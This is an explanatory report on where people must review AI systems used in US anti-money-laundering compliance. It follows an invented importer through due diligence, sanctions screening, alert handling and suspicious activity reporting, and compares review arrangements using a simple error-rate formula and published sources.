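# Human oversight of AI in customer due diligence, sanctions screening and suspicious activity reporting

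## From opening an account to filing a suspicious activity report

Money laundering is the practice of passing criminal proceeds through legitimate accounts and businesses until their origin is hard to trace. To fight it, most countries require financial firms to find out who their customers are, refuse to deal with people and organizations under sanctions, monitor transactions, and report those that look criminal to the authorities. In the United States, the main law is the Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) of 1970. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury, administers it and receives the reports.

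Software has long done part of this work, mostly by applying simple rules to transactions. AI systems now also rate customers, dismiss alerts, assemble case files and draft suspicious activity reports. An institution that hands these steps to AI is still responsible for the outcome, so it has to determine where a person must decide and what makes that person's review effective. The answer differs by step, because a mistake does far more harm at some steps than at others.

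### The duties in outline

The Act covers many businesses besides banks. FinCEN's April proposal to rewrite its program rules (FinCEN, 2026) lists eleven kinds of institution, including casinos, insurers, securities brokers and money services businesses (MSBs). MSBs are non-bank firms such as money transmitters, currency exchangers and check cashers, and they include many crypto firms.

Each institution must run an anti-money laundering program with four "pillars": internal policies and controls, a compliance officer, staff training and an independent audit. In 1992, Congress authorized the Treasury to require these programs. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 made them mandatory and added requirements on identifying customers. FinCEN later added a fifth pillar for some institutions, customer due diligence (CDD): identifying a customer and its owners, understanding the purpose of the account, and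 keeping this information current. The industry often calls this know-your-customer (KYC) review.

The best-known product of this work is the suspicious activity report (SAR), a confidential report to FinCEN about suspected crime. Sanctions screening falls under separate laws. Another Treasury office, the Office of Foreign Assets Control, enforces them.

### One customer, step by step

Suppose Northfield Furnishings, an invented small furniture importer in Ohio, wants to pay workshops in Vietnam through a money transmitter. The transmitter first confirms that the company exists and verifies the identity of Dana Cole, who is applying on its behalf. The eCFR's *Rules for Money Services Businesses*, part of the government's continuously updated online text of federal regulations, leave the method largely to the firm. The firm's written program must include procedures for verifying customers'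 identity, but the rules list the exact data (name, date of birth, address, identification number) only for prepaid products. The transmitter's first decision is whether to accept the evidence, ask for more, or turn the company away.

The next step is to identify the beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control the company. Cole holds 70 percent and Marcus Webb 30. If Northfield had gone to a bank, a federal rule would have required the bank to identify everyone with 25 percent or more, plus one person who runs the business. Crowell & Moring's *FinCEN Proposes Changes to the Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Rule* (2026) lists the institutions the rule covers as banks, broker-dealers, mutual funds and two kinds of futures firm. The rule does not cover MSBs, so this transmitter collects the names under its own risk-based program. Even when a bank verifies Webb's identity, that does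 not establish that he owns 30 percent of the company. National Law Review's *FinCEN's Proposed CDD Rule* notes that the bank may rely on what the customer tells it unless it has facts that cast doubt on the information, so somebody has to decide whether it has such facts.

The transmitter then gives Northfield a risk rating. Foreign payments and a short trading history raise the risk, but Northfield is an ordinary business with an obvious reason to pay Vietnamese workshops, so it is rated medium. From then on, the rating determines how closely the transmitter watches the account and whether the customer gets enhanced due diligence, the deeper review for higher-risk customers.

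Screening software checks the company, its owners and its payees against the sanctions lists. The director of one workshop shares a name with a listed person. An analyst compares their dates of birth, finds a twenty-year gap and dismisses the match. If the analyst is wrong, money could reach a sanctioned person the same day.

For two months Northfield sends about $6,000 every other week to the same three workshops. Then, in early March, it makes fourteen transfers in nine days, each a little under $3,000, to nine individuals in a country where it has never bought anything. The monitoring system raises an alert, a flag that a person or software must resolve. It does so because staff chose months earlier which patterns the system looks for and at what amounts, and those choices also determine which transactions no reviewer will ever see.

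Real transmitters report similar patterns. In an August 2026 analysis of suspected human smuggling, FinCEN found that MSBs had filed about 97 percent of the reports. The MSBs described payments outside a customer's usual pattern and suspected structuring, or splitting sums to stay under a reporting or recordkeeping limit. In 59 percent of their reports, they cited the lack of a verifiable family tie between sender and recipient.

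A first-line reviewer then either closes the alert or escalates it to an investigator. Wrongly closing an alert is harder to detect than escalating one needlessly. An investigator who spends hours on a needless escalation will notice the error, but a wrongly closed alert is normally recorded only within the firm, and nobody looks at it again unless a later audit happens to select it.

Northfield's alert is escalated to an investigator, who pulls the payment history, searches public records on the nine recipients and asks Cole for invoices. Cole sends two with the same invoice number. Firms sometimes hesitate to ask such questions because the law forbids them to reveal that a SAR exists. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly (2026 Q3)* (2026) describes a joint statement of September 2, 2026, in which FinCEN and the federal banking agencies told banks and credit unions that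 they may ask about the purpose of a transaction or the source of funds. Under the MSB rules, too, the report is secret but the underlying facts are not. The investigator must decide when the evidence is good enough to stop investigating.

Then someone with authority, often the BSA officer, decides whether to file. The legal test covers what the firm has "reason to suspect" as well as what it does suspect. In this case the officer decides to file, and the investigator writes the narrative, the free-text part of the SAR that describes what happened for police. Law360's *With Precautions, AI Can Help With Suspicious Activity Filings* (2024) lists faults that examiners commonly find: narratives that omit the who, what, when, where or why, reports that leave out connected parties, and late filing because of backlogs. The investigator therefore also has to decide what to include. The transmitter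 sends the report to FinCEN and keeps a copy, with the supporting documents, for five years.

Filing does not by itself require the transmitter to close the account. The last decision is whether to keep Northfield as a customer, restrict its account or close it. If Northfield stays and the transfers continue, the transmitter may file a follow-up report, called a continuing SAR.

### Deadlines, thresholds and examiners

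A firm must file within 30 calendar days of first detecting facts that may justify a report. Those facts may emerge some time after the alert. If Northfield's investigator found the duplicate invoices on March 12, and the firm had detected no such facts earlier, the SAR is due by April 11. If a crime is under way and needs immediate attention, the firm must also telephone law enforcement at once.

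The eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions* allows a bank that has identified no suspect another 30 days to find one, up to a limit of 60 days in total. The MSB rules contain no such extension.

| | Bank | Money transmitter |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest reportable suspicious transaction | $5,000 | $2,000 |
| Filing deadline | 30 days from detection | 30 days from detection |
| Deadline without a suspect | 60 days at most | 30 days |
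| Federal beneficial ownership rule | Applies | Does not apply |
| Examiners | Federal banking agencies | FinCEN or its delegates; state regulators |

The $5,000 threshold for banks has exceptions. Banks must report insider abuse in any amount, and criminal violations of $25,000 or more even without a suspect, according to the examination manual of the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council, the joint body of the bank regulators (FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress on September 15, 2026 that the department was working on higher reporting thresholds that would also give banks credit for how long they have known a customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*.

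Under the MSB rules, FinCEN "or its delegatees" examine MSBs. The rules do not name the federal delegate, but practitioners generally understand it to be the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). The rules also allow state authorities to demand the documents behind a SAR where state law requires the business to comply with the BSA. A transmitter with customers in many states can therefore face several examiners with different practices.

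### Who answers for the work

The duty to file rests on the institution. The eCFR text for MSBs lets a transmitter and the shops that act as its agents divide the drafting of policies, but makes each business solely responsible for carrying out its own obligations. According to Law360, an institution likewise cannot shift its liability for SARs to the company that owns the AI tool.

The rules require each firm to put one named person in charge of daily compliance. Banks usually call this person the BSA officer. In an MSB, this person must make sure that the business files its reports properly, keeps its program up to date and trains its staff. An employee may carry out the independent review of the program, but the compliance officer may not review their own work. Bank regulators expect a bank's board to approve the program. The MSB rules have no equivalent, although FinCEN proposed in 2024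 to require board approval and oversight for every type of institution.

Since the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020, the duty to establish, maintain and enforce a program must remain with, and "be performed by, persons in the United States" whom regulators can reach. A "person" in law can be a company, so the clause does not require a human to make the decision at each step. But an institution cannot defend itself by saying that a vendor's system or an offshore team was in charge.

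The three civil penalties in FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), worth over $1.3 billion together, also fell on institutions: TD Bank, a California casino, and Brink's Global Services, which FinCEN classes as an MSB. FinCEN can investigate individuals too, so a BSA officer has personal reasons to care about which alerts the software closes.

### How many reports there are, and how many anyone uses

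Institutions filed 4.8 million SARs in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, up from 4.3 million three years earlier. FinCEN attributes 2.8 million to banks and other depository institutions and 1.26 million to MSBs. Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026) uses FinCEN's data but gives a lower total of 4.1 million for calendar year 2025, an increase of 8 percent. The most likely reason for the gap is that the lower count leaves out continuing and corrected reports. Butler (2026), in *More SARs, not better ones*, estimates that these add about 20 percent to the published total, which would bring 4.1 million close to FinCEN's annual figure. Neither FinCEN nor Forvis Mazars explains the difference.

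According to Butler, an average community bank files less than one SAR a week, while the largest institutions file more than 500 a day. A change of method at a few big banks can therefore noticeably change the national total.

False positives, the alerts on innocent activity, are harder to count. FinCEN's annual review covers the reports that firms file but not the alerts they close without filing, so it can't be used to calculate a false-positive rate. No official count supports the figures of 90 percent or more that the industry often cites.

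The usefulness of reports is a little better documented, mostly by agencies with an interest in showing it. IRS Criminal Investigation told FinCEN that 88.6 percent of the cases it opened in fiscal 2025 had a main subject who appeared in at least one BSA report. But BSA reports include routine reports of large cash transactions, and a report can sit in the database without having helped anyone. A stricter measure is the share of cases that began with a BSA report, which the agency put at 11.7 percent. Nine in ten of those began with a SAR, so SARs started roughly one in ten of the agency's investigations.

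In the FBI's five listed case programs, about 20,000 SARs named FBI subjects during the year, equivalent to 0.4 percent of the 4.8 million filings. This gives a rough idea of how many SARs match no open FBI case, but it understates use because hundreds of other agencies search the database and old reports can matter years later. In FinCEN's own survey, 91 percent of responding users called the data valuable. About 1,400 people answered, and FinCEN warns that low response rates may limit the survey's value.

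Nobody publishes the share of SARs that investigators use. According to MeriTalk, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress, found that law enforcement agencies usually do not track it, so FinCEN cannot tell banks which reports helped. Baumann (2022) described the same gap from the perspective of credit unions, which had long asked for feedback. GAO also found that agencies accessed only a small percentage of cash transaction reports, but that finding does not cover SARs.

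Because of this missing feedback, a firm can train an AI system to imitate its past filing decisions but can seldom tell it which filings were good. Firms also have an incentive to file more reports. Jim Richards, a former BSA chief at Wells Fargo whom Butler interviewed, says that nobody has ever got into trouble for filing too much, and he expects AI to bring more SARs and "not necessarily better" ones. This is one practitioner's forecast, but the TD Bank case, which concerned reports the bank failed to file, is consistent with his reasoning.

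### Four kinds of automation

The regulations have always allowed automation. Under the rules for money services businesses, firms with automated data processing "should integrate their compliance procedures with such systems." But "automation" now covers four quite different things, and a single product may contain all of them.

Fixed rules are the oldest method. A person writes a condition, such as more than five transfers under $3,000 within ten days, and the software flags every customer who meets it. Anyone can see why Northfield's alert fired. But a rule catches only what its author thought of, and a customer who guesses the limit can stay below it.

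Statistical scoring replaces the written condition with a number. A model calculates how far an account's activity departs from its own history, or how closely it resembles earlier cases that ended in a SAR. It might have flagged Northfield because of the new country and the private recipients, without any rule about either. People still choose the score that triggers an alert. If past reviewers wrongly closed a certain type of case, a model that learns from their decisions will give that type low scores.

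In generative drafting, a language model turns case material into prose, typically the first draft of a SAR narrative. According to Law360, the benefit is faster and better narratives, especially for firms with a backlog. The danger is that a fluent sentence may contain a wrong fact, for instance that Webb ordered the transfers when the records show that Cole did.

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that uses tools to carry out several steps. It opens the alert, searches the payment records, looks up the recipients, compares the invoices, writes the case file and recommends closing or escalating. In April 2026, Butler described such systems as beginning to move into real use, and expected that a small team that now handles a few cases a week could handle dozens. The person who reviews the case file sees only the evidence the agent fetched. If the agent never looked at one of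 the invoices, the file can still seem complete.

An agent may find in minutes what took Northfield's investigator two days. The 30-day filing period arguably starts as soon as it does, even if no one at the firm has opened the file.

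## What counts as human oversight, and how to decide what to delegate

When a bank tells its examiner that "a person reviews the AI's work", it may mean that an investigator reads every case before the bank acts on it, or that someone looks through a list of closed alerts once a quarter. Both are common, but they protect the bank to very different degrees. They differ in when a person sees the output and what that person can still change.

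### Four arrangements, one alert

Suppose an AI agent handles the March alert on Northfield Furnishings, which covers fourteen transfers of just under $3,000 to nine strangers. The agent wrongly concludes that the alert should be closed because Northfield is an importer and importers pay people abroad.

In the arrangement usually called human in the loop, none of the agent's conclusions takes effect until a person accepts it. A reviewer opens the file, notices that none of the nine recipients is a supplier, and sends the alert to an investigator. The drawback is that someone must also open every other file.

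Under supervision with power to intervene, also called human on the loop, the agent closes the alert itself. A supervisor watches the closures as they happen and can reopen one or stop the agent. The supervisor may not notice Northfield among several hundred closures that day unless something makes it stand out, such as a warning about first payments to a new country. A firm can strengthen this oversight by holding each closure for a day before it takes effect.

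With sampling after the fact, nobody watches while alerts are being closed. At the end of the month, a quality reviewer draws a random tenth of the closed alerts, so Northfield has a one in ten chance of being selected. If it is, the firm can reopen the case and still report it, but the recipients will have had the money for weeks.

With no review, the closure stands unless a later alert, an auditor or the police happen to bring the case back.

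The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, also lists four levels of human involvement, but three of them are forms of approval: of every action, of significant steps, or only of critical ones such as a payment above a set amount. At the fourth level, a person observes and the firm may audit afterwards. This combines live supervision with later sampling, which need to be kept separate for a sanctions match or a payment because only a live supervisor can stop the money. According to the National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”*, American bank examiners now have definitions of "in the loop" and "on the loop" that match the ones above.

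Sampling counts as oversight only if the reviewer can act on what they find. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes oversight as supervision by a person who typically has authority to influence the system or its effects, and includes reversing faulty decisions. A quality reviewer who can reopen Northfield's alert or have the agent's instructions changed meets that description, but one who only enters a score in a quarterly report does not.

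### When approval is real

A reviewer's approval is meaningful when they have the authority to overrule the machine, can see the underlying evidence, have enough time and competence to judge it, and sometimes do overrule the machine. The first three conditions follow closely from the work of Sterz and colleagues. They argue that a person's oversight is effective only if the person has causal power (an available action that changes the outcome), epistemic access (enough knowledge to choose that action), self-control (including the ability to stay attentive) and fitting intentions (wanting to reduce the risk). Their argument is conceptual, so it gives firms a list of conditions to look for but doesn't measure how often real reviewers meet them.

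A reviewer can lack authority even when the screen has a "reject" button. Sterz and colleagues call such choices pseudo-options, and give the examples of a stop button that does not work and a workplace that ignores the person's actions by default. In compliance, an example would be a rejected draft that goes back to the same agent, which rewords and resubmits it until somebody accepts. There is some evidence that lacking a meaningful choice also affects the reviewer. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of human oversight involving a drone crash, participants without such a choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash than those who had one. These were reported feelings about a drone crash, so they only suggest how bank staff might feel.

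Attention depends on the job as well as the person. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, where so little happens that a normal person's mind wanders. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops and research into job design, adds that people need to see their contribution as meaningful and to develop mastery of the task. Clearing a queue of near-identical alerts gives people little sense of meaning and little chance to develop mastery.

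Suppose an AI agent drafts one-page notes explaining why alerts should be closed, and one reviewer approves 400 of them a day. In an eight-hour day with no breaks, the reviewer has 72 seconds for each note.

The reviewer may well have authority, but approving is always easier if it takes one click and rejecting takes a paragraph of explanation. For high-risk actions, IMDA suggests asking for a written justification before the reviewer either approves or rejects. That removes the imbalance but takes time this reviewer does not have.

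Checking the evidence is a bigger problem. Northfield's draft might wrongly describe the transfers as fitting the customer's usual payments to foreign suppliers. To find the error, the reviewer has to open the payment history and compare nine names with three known workshops, which takes more than 72 seconds. IMDA advises firms to keep approval requests short, avoid long logs and add useful details such as a confidence score. This is sensible for a tired reader, but a summary by the agent that made the mistake will probably repeat it, so the reviewer also needs easy access to the records. IMDA also cautions that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain what it did.

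Checking 400 drafts a day for even five minutes each would take more than 33 hours, the work of over four people. If the drafts were full suspicious activity reports, the work would take far longer. *Agentic AI for Financial Crime Compliance* (Axelsen, Licht and Damsgaard, 2025) cites benchmarks of about two hours for an average case, or about 800 hours for 400 cases.

The remaining check is how often reviewers overrule the system. IMDA recommends tracking how often they reject or change the agent's work and how fast they respond, because low rates and short times may be signs of rubber-stamping. If a reviewer receives 400 drafts a day and one in twenty is wrong, rejecting none in a month of twenty working days lets 400 wrong drafts through. But a very good system would also lead to few rejections, so the firm has to slip in some drafts it knows are wrong to tell whether the reviewer is rubber-stamping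 or the system is good.

The reviewer in this example has too little time and evidence to check the output properly, however skilled they are. The arrangement is closer to no review than to approval of every output, whatever the procedure manual calls it.

### How many errors review removes

A short formula makes the comparison exact. Let *e* be the share of the AI's outputs that are wrong, *r* the share of outputs that people review, and *d* the share of errors they catch among the outputs they review. Reviewers then remove a fraction *rd* of all errors, and the error rate that remains is

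*e*(1 − *rd*).

The table uses *e* = 5 percent. The catch rates are illustrations, not measurements.

| Arrangement | *r* | *d* | Remaining error rate | Errors left in 10,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful review of everything | 100% | 90% | 0.5% | 50 |
| Hurried review of everything | 100% | 30% | 3.5% | 350 |
| Careful review of a random tenth | 10% | 90% | 4.55% | 455 |
| No review | 0% | – | 5% | 500 |

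The random sample is almost useless here as a filter, but the firm can learn from it. Careful reviewers who sample 1,000 outputs will find about 45 errors, enough to see what kind of case the system gets wrong. If the firm then halves the system's error rate to 2.5 percent and keeps sampling, about 2.3 percent of outputs remain wrong, fewer than if reviewers hurried through every output.

Hurried reviewers also make the AI look more accurate than it is. If the true error rate is 5 percent and reviewers catch 30 percent of the errors, they report a rate of 1.5 percent, and management may conclude that it can delegate more to the AI.

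The formula treats all errors as equally serious and assumes that the firm can still repair the ones it finds, which is not true of a payment that has already gone out. It also assumes that reviewers never change a correct output to a wrong one, although Sterz and colleagues note that people sometimes override accurate outputs. If reviewers who check everything wrongly change 1 percent of the correct outputs, they add 0.95 percentage points of new errors. This raises the lowest error rate in the table from 0.5 percent to 1.45 percent.

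### The dispute over approving everything

Many compliance officers want people to approve whatever the AI produces, at least where it bears on suspicion. Moody's *Managing team size to include AI Coworkers* reports that they have told their regulators this. Under this approach, staff review, validate and approve generated outputs, and people in named compliance roles decide what an investigation concludes, whether activity is suspicious and whether to report it. AI starts with administrative work such as summarizing documents and formatting case files, and staff spend the time saved on higher-risk cases. Moody's sells to compliance departments and has a reason to reassure them, but there are real arguments for the approach. The institution is liable for every mistake, so it wants to find mistakes before they take effect. A person who approved a decision can also be asked to explain it. As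 the table shows, careful review of everything leaves the fewest errors.

Firms that are starting to use agents reply that people who have to review everything do not stay careful. The Bank of England (2026) held three roundtables with banks and insurers in late 2025, where participants said agentic AI challenged the idea of a human in the loop. Several wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what the whole system can do. The Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record that in February 2026, members of a panel drawn from banks, technology firms and universities expected the human in the loop to become "increasingly strained". One member thought errors might become hard to detect, and that firms might have to monitor a system's individual components in real time rather than its outputs. These are the participants' views, not the Bank's policy, and firms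 have a financial interest in needing fewer reviewers. But IMDA, which has no such interest, also calls continuous human oversight of all agent workflows impractical at scale.

Alert volumes can be extreme. Axelsen and colleagues built a prototype with a Danish start-up that was applying for a crypto license. AI agents handled onboarding, monitoring, alert triage, investigation and reporting, "without positioning humans as the primary counterpart in every decision". Fixed rules did the checks that have definite answers, and the agents passed exceptions to people. In a test on about 816,000 trades in gaming collections on OpenSea, a marketplace for digital collectibles, the prototype's scoring rules raised just over three million alerts. A person approving 400 a day would need about thirty years to clear them. The total is partly a result of the method, since one trade could raise several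 alerts, and better rules would reduce it before any AI was involved. Even then, no plausible team could read the remaining alerts carefully.

The disagreement depends largely on how fast the catch rate falls as reviewers have more outputs to check, and on whether the firm can tell in advance where the errors are. Suppose reviewers check only the tenth of outputs that look riskiest, and this tenth contains half of all the errors. If they catch 90 percent of the errors in that tenth, 2.75 percent of all outputs remain wrong, compared with 3.5 percent after hurried review of everything. The two approaches leave equally many errors when the chosen tenth contains a third of them, so a firm that cannot pick out risky cases that well gains nothing from selective review.

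Sterz and colleagues point to conformal prediction as one technique for choosing which cases a person should review. The system gives a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, say 95 percent. If the set for an alert contains only "close", the system acts. If it contains both "close" and "escalate", a person decides. In some tasks, people who chose only from such a set did better than people who had every option. However, the guarantee holds only on average, and only while new cases resemble the old ones. Money launderers have a strong incentive to change their methods, so a firm that reviews selectively also needs to review a random sample of the cases the system was sure about.

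In June 2024, Michael Hsu, then acting head of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, took a position between the two. ABA Banking Journal's *Hsu* (2024) reports that he expected AI to supply inputs to human decisions at first, then work as a co-pilot, and finally act as an agent. He wanted banks to have controls and clear accountability in place before each move to the next stage.

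The reply is persuasive for high-volume work but much weaker elsewhere. A community bank that files only a few SARs a month loses almost nothing by having a person study each one. In a large bank's alert queue, a rule that people approve everything mostly means that reviewers get 72 seconds per draft.

### Choosing an arrangement for each step

Five considerations help a firm decide how much of a step to hand over.

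A reviewer can check some answers against a record, such as whether a date of birth matches the passport, and can test a large number of them with little effort. But there is no record for checking whether Cole's explanation for the transfers is believable.

Ambiguity is a related but separate problem. Two experienced investigators may read the same complete file and disagree about whether the activity is suspicious. When they do, the firm cannot easily say what the AI's error rate is, which makes the formula above hard to apply.

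Wrongly closing an alert and needlessly escalating one rarely cost the same. Suppose an investigator's review of an alert costs $100 and a missed case costs $50,000 in penalties, rework and harm. Closing the alert without that review is then cheaper only if the chance that it is reportable is below 1 in 500. Both figures are invented, and a firm must meet its duty to report whatever the cost. The calculation still shows why a firm might let an agent escalate alerts freely, since a person will see them, but restrict which ones it may close.

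Review is useful only while an action can still be stopped or reversed. IMDA lists irreversible actions, such as payments and messages to outsiders, among those that should wait for approval, and notes that the obligations an action triggers can also make it hard to undo. In one case IMDA describes, the software company Dayos scored its internal IT requests on severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step. An agent resolved the lowest-risk 60 percent on its own, with a cross-section audited every two weeks. An engineer had to approve the agent's proposals for the next 30 percent, and the agent did not handle the remaining 10 percent. Mistakes with requests such as password resets do relatively little harm, but the method would also suit a queue of compliance alerts.

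Finally, the law may reserve a decision to people. The European Union's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation, which applies to most firms from July 10, 2027, permits automated decisions but requires "meaningful human intervention" in decisions to accept, refuse or keep a customer, to carry out or refuse a one-off transaction, and to raise or lower the level of due diligence. The customer may ask for an explanation and challenge the result, except where it concerns a suspicion report. Closing alerts is not on the list of decisions that require human intervention. The US program rules do not require a human decision at each step.

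A single private banking task can combine these considerations. At Bank of Singapore, a subsidiary of OCBC, agents extract figures from tax filings, company reports and property documents and draft a memo on where a client's wealth came from. Reviewers can check the figures against the documents. Deciding whether the story is plausible takes judgment, so people review the work after the documents have been assessed and again before anyone relies on the memo, and the agents don't decide whether to onboard the client.

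The table applies the same reasoning to the steps of Northfield's case. It combines the considerations above, and no regulator has issued it as a rule.

| Step | Record to check against; ambiguity | Costlier error | Can the firm undo it? | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying data from identity documents | Yes; low | Wrong identity on file | Yes | Sampling |
| Changing a risk rating | Partly; medium | Rating too low | Yes, but not the alerts missed meanwhile | Approval; EU law will require human intervention if due diligence changes |
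| Refusing or closing an account | Partly; high | Innocent customer loses service, or criminal keeps it | With difficulty | Approval; EU law will require human intervention |
| Dismissing a sanctions match on clear data | Yes; low | Payment to a sanctioned person | Not after payment | Supervision plus sampling |
| Dismissing a sanctions match on thin data | No; high | Payment to a sanctioned person | Not after payment | Approval |
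| Escalating an alert | Partly; medium | Wasted hours | Yes | No separate review; an investigator sees it next |
| Closing a routine alert | Partly; medium | Missed case | Only if someone reopens it | Sampling plus review of risky cases |
| Closing an unusual alert | Partly; high | Missed case | Only if someone reopens it | Approval |
| Gathering records for a case | Yes; low | Missing document | Yes, until the decision | Sampling plus the investigator's own check |
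| Drafting a SAR narrative | Yes; medium | False statement to police | Partly, by correcting the report | Approval |
| Deciding whether to file | No; high | Missed report | Partly, by filing late | Approval; simple structuring reports are the likeliest exception |

The rows depend on one another. If an AI system had rated Northfield low-risk in January, the March alert might have counted as routine, and a reviewer checking a sample would have had a one in ten chance of seeing it. IMDA warns that a mistake in one step can grow in the steps that follow. Even without that effect, if cases pass through five automated steps that are each right 98 percent of the time, and the errors are independent, almost one in ten will contain a mistake. A firm that tests each step separately can miss this because each result looks good, so it also needs to follow some whole cases from account opening to the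 final decision.

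## Customer due diligence: checking identity, rating risk and refusing customers

Customer due diligence comes first, so its mistakes affect every later step. Much of the work is clerical, though, and AI agents already do large parts of it.

### A lender that automated four cases in five

*Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes how AI agents took over the identity checks for an American consumer credit product. Before that, staff and fixed rules together handled about 100 cases a day, and the median case took two to three days. Reviewers worked in several systems and left unstructured notes, so the lender could not always reconstruct why it had rejected an applicant.

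In the new system, a coordinating agent runs four others in a fixed order. The first verifies the identity document, and the second retrieves data from a credit bureau. The third works out which rules on bank transfers apply, and the fourth decides whether the applicant needs extra verification. The coordinating agent then recommends that the lender pass, refer or reject the applicant, and gives reasons.

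The agents completed about four in five cases the same day without a human reviewer. People completed the rest within a week, so a referred applicant may now wait longer than under the old process. The paper does not separate the cases the agents completed into approvals and rejections. The split matters because the lender can keep monitoring an applicant it wrongly approved, but not one it wrongly rejected.

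The record-keeping is the strongest part of the design. Every tool the agents use must carry the case number, and each policy lookup stores the document, its version and the time. At first the logs were not linked to individual cases. Once the team added the case number, internal auditors could use it alone to retrace all the agents' steps. Developers had to change and retest every tool to add it, so a firm starting now should require the case number before building the tools.

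In the most serious failure, the agents kept applying an outdated policy. The compliance team had dropped the extra verification for applicants above a certain credit score, but the new policy was still awaiting a person's sign-off. Internal audit found the problem, which the system's own monitoring had missed. The paper attributes the delay to the sign-off step but elsewhere describes that step as the remedy the team introduced afterwards, so its role is unclear.

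Outsiders cannot check any of this, because the lender's operational and audit records are confidential. The paper gives no error rates, so readers cannot tell how many impostors the agents accepted or how many genuine applicants they rejected. It proves mathematically that, under stated assumptions, a case passes the final record check only if it meets five conditions, such as using a current policy and only permitted tools. The paper also notes that a complete record can still document a wrong decision.

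### Reading identity documents

Software reads the name, date of birth and document number from an image of an identity document, checks the layout and security features, and often compares the photograph with a selfie. Its common errors are clerical, such as reading an 8 as a 3. The machine-readable lines on a passport include check digits calculated from the other characters, so a single misread digit in the passport number causes a mismatch, and a person is seldom needed to find such errors.

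Forgery is hard to detect because image generators can produce a convincing picture of a document that never existed, along with a matching face. A reviewer looking at the same picture has no better evidence than the software had. The reviewer can help by getting other evidence, for example by asking for a second document or calling the company on a number listed in a public register.

Firms can also rely less on pictures by reading the chip in a modern passport. The chip holds data that the issuing country has digitally signed, and a forger cannot reproduce the signature by editing an image. Biometric Update's *European Union sets new identity verification standards under AMLR* reports that the EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) has sent draft standards to the European Commission. The draft requires checks for forgery and tampering, and accepts secure electronic identification,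 including the planned European digital identity wallets. Firms could use other digital methods only case by case and with a justification. These checks leave people to handle the exceptions, such as an applicant whose passport has expired or whose name differs between two documents.

### Tracing beneficial owners

The 25 percent test for beneficial owners also counts indirect stakes. Northfield Furnishings is easy because Cole and Webb hold their shares themselves. Suppose instead that Cole held 50 percent, a company called Harbor held 30 percent, and another called Bayside held 20 percent. Lena Ortiz owns half of Harbor and 60 percent of Bayside. The usual method multiplies the stakes along each chain and adds the results:

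0.5 × 30% + 0.6 × 20% = 27%.

Ortiz is therefore a beneficial owner. Software does this calculation correctly, but first it has to identify "Lena Ortiz" in one register and "L. M. Ortiz" in another as the same person. If it treats them as two people, it finds stakes of 15 and 12 percent, and the bank asks about neither. If it merges two different people, it reports an owner who doesn't exist. *AI Application in Anti-Money Laundering for Sustainable and Transparent Financial Systems* (Nie, Liu and Wang, 2025) describes how AI can link scattered records into a single view of a customer. The Ortiz example shows why a firm should test that linking separately from the arithmetic.

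A person is better placed than an AI agent to judge why a corporate structure exists. Layers of holding companies may result from inheritance, tax planning or an attempt to hide an owner, and the ownership chart can look the same in all three cases. One of AMLA's draft standards would require firms to assess whether a structure obscures ownership, according to RegTech Analyst's *Why AMLA’s Article 12 demands a new approach to corporate due diligence*, which draws on a vendor's white paper. An agent can list the layers and flag those with no visible business, but a person still has to ask the customer about them and decide whether the answer is believable.

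### What FinCEN's November proposal would change

American reviewers may soon collect ownership information less often but ask more sensitive questions. On November 17, 2026, FinCEN proposed changes to its customer due diligence rule to carry out part of a May executive order. Comments are due by January 19, 2027, and a final rule would take effect 90 days after publication.

One change concerns the individual taxpayer identification number (ITIN), which the IRS issues to people who need a tax number but aren't eligible for a Social Security number. The table draws on summaries by the law firms WilmerHale (*FinCEN Proposes Revisions To Beneficial Owner Information Collection*, 2026), Holland & Knight (*FinCEN Proposes Changes To Customer Due Diligence Requirements For Financial Institutions*, 2026) and Crowell & Moring.

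| | December 2026 | Under the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| When a bank must identify owners | At the first account, when facts cast doubt on earlier information, and when its risk-based procedures call for it (relief granted in February 2026) | The same occasions, written permanently into the rule |
| Identifying number | May be an ITIN | Social Security number; for non-US persons also a passport, alien identification card or certain other government documents; no ITIN |
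| Source of the information | The customer | The customer or a third party, but the customer must certify it |
| Immigration and work status | Rule does not mention it | Bank may ask if risk indicators or supervisory concerns justify it |

WilmerHale welcomes the first change because repeated collection annoys customers and produces little. But a bank that no longer collects this information at every new account depends more on noticing when what it has on file has become doubtful. If an AI agent checks company registers every night and finds that an owner has sold their stake, the bank arguably knows this even if no employee has opened the agent's message, so somebody has to be responsible for reading those messages.

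The ITIN change could easily cause software errors. The National Law Review points out that the separate rules on identifying customers would still allow taxpayer numbers for non-US persons. The same woman could open a personal account with an ITIN but would need another document to be listed as a company's owner. Software that applied the same identification number rule to both cases would get one of them wrong.

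An AI agent could use third-party sources to fill in the ownership form before the customer sees it. This would save time, but the customer may sign an official-looking form without checking it, leaving the bank with wrong information that the customer has certified as correct. The bank could avoid this by asking customers to name their owners first and then comparing their answers with those sources.

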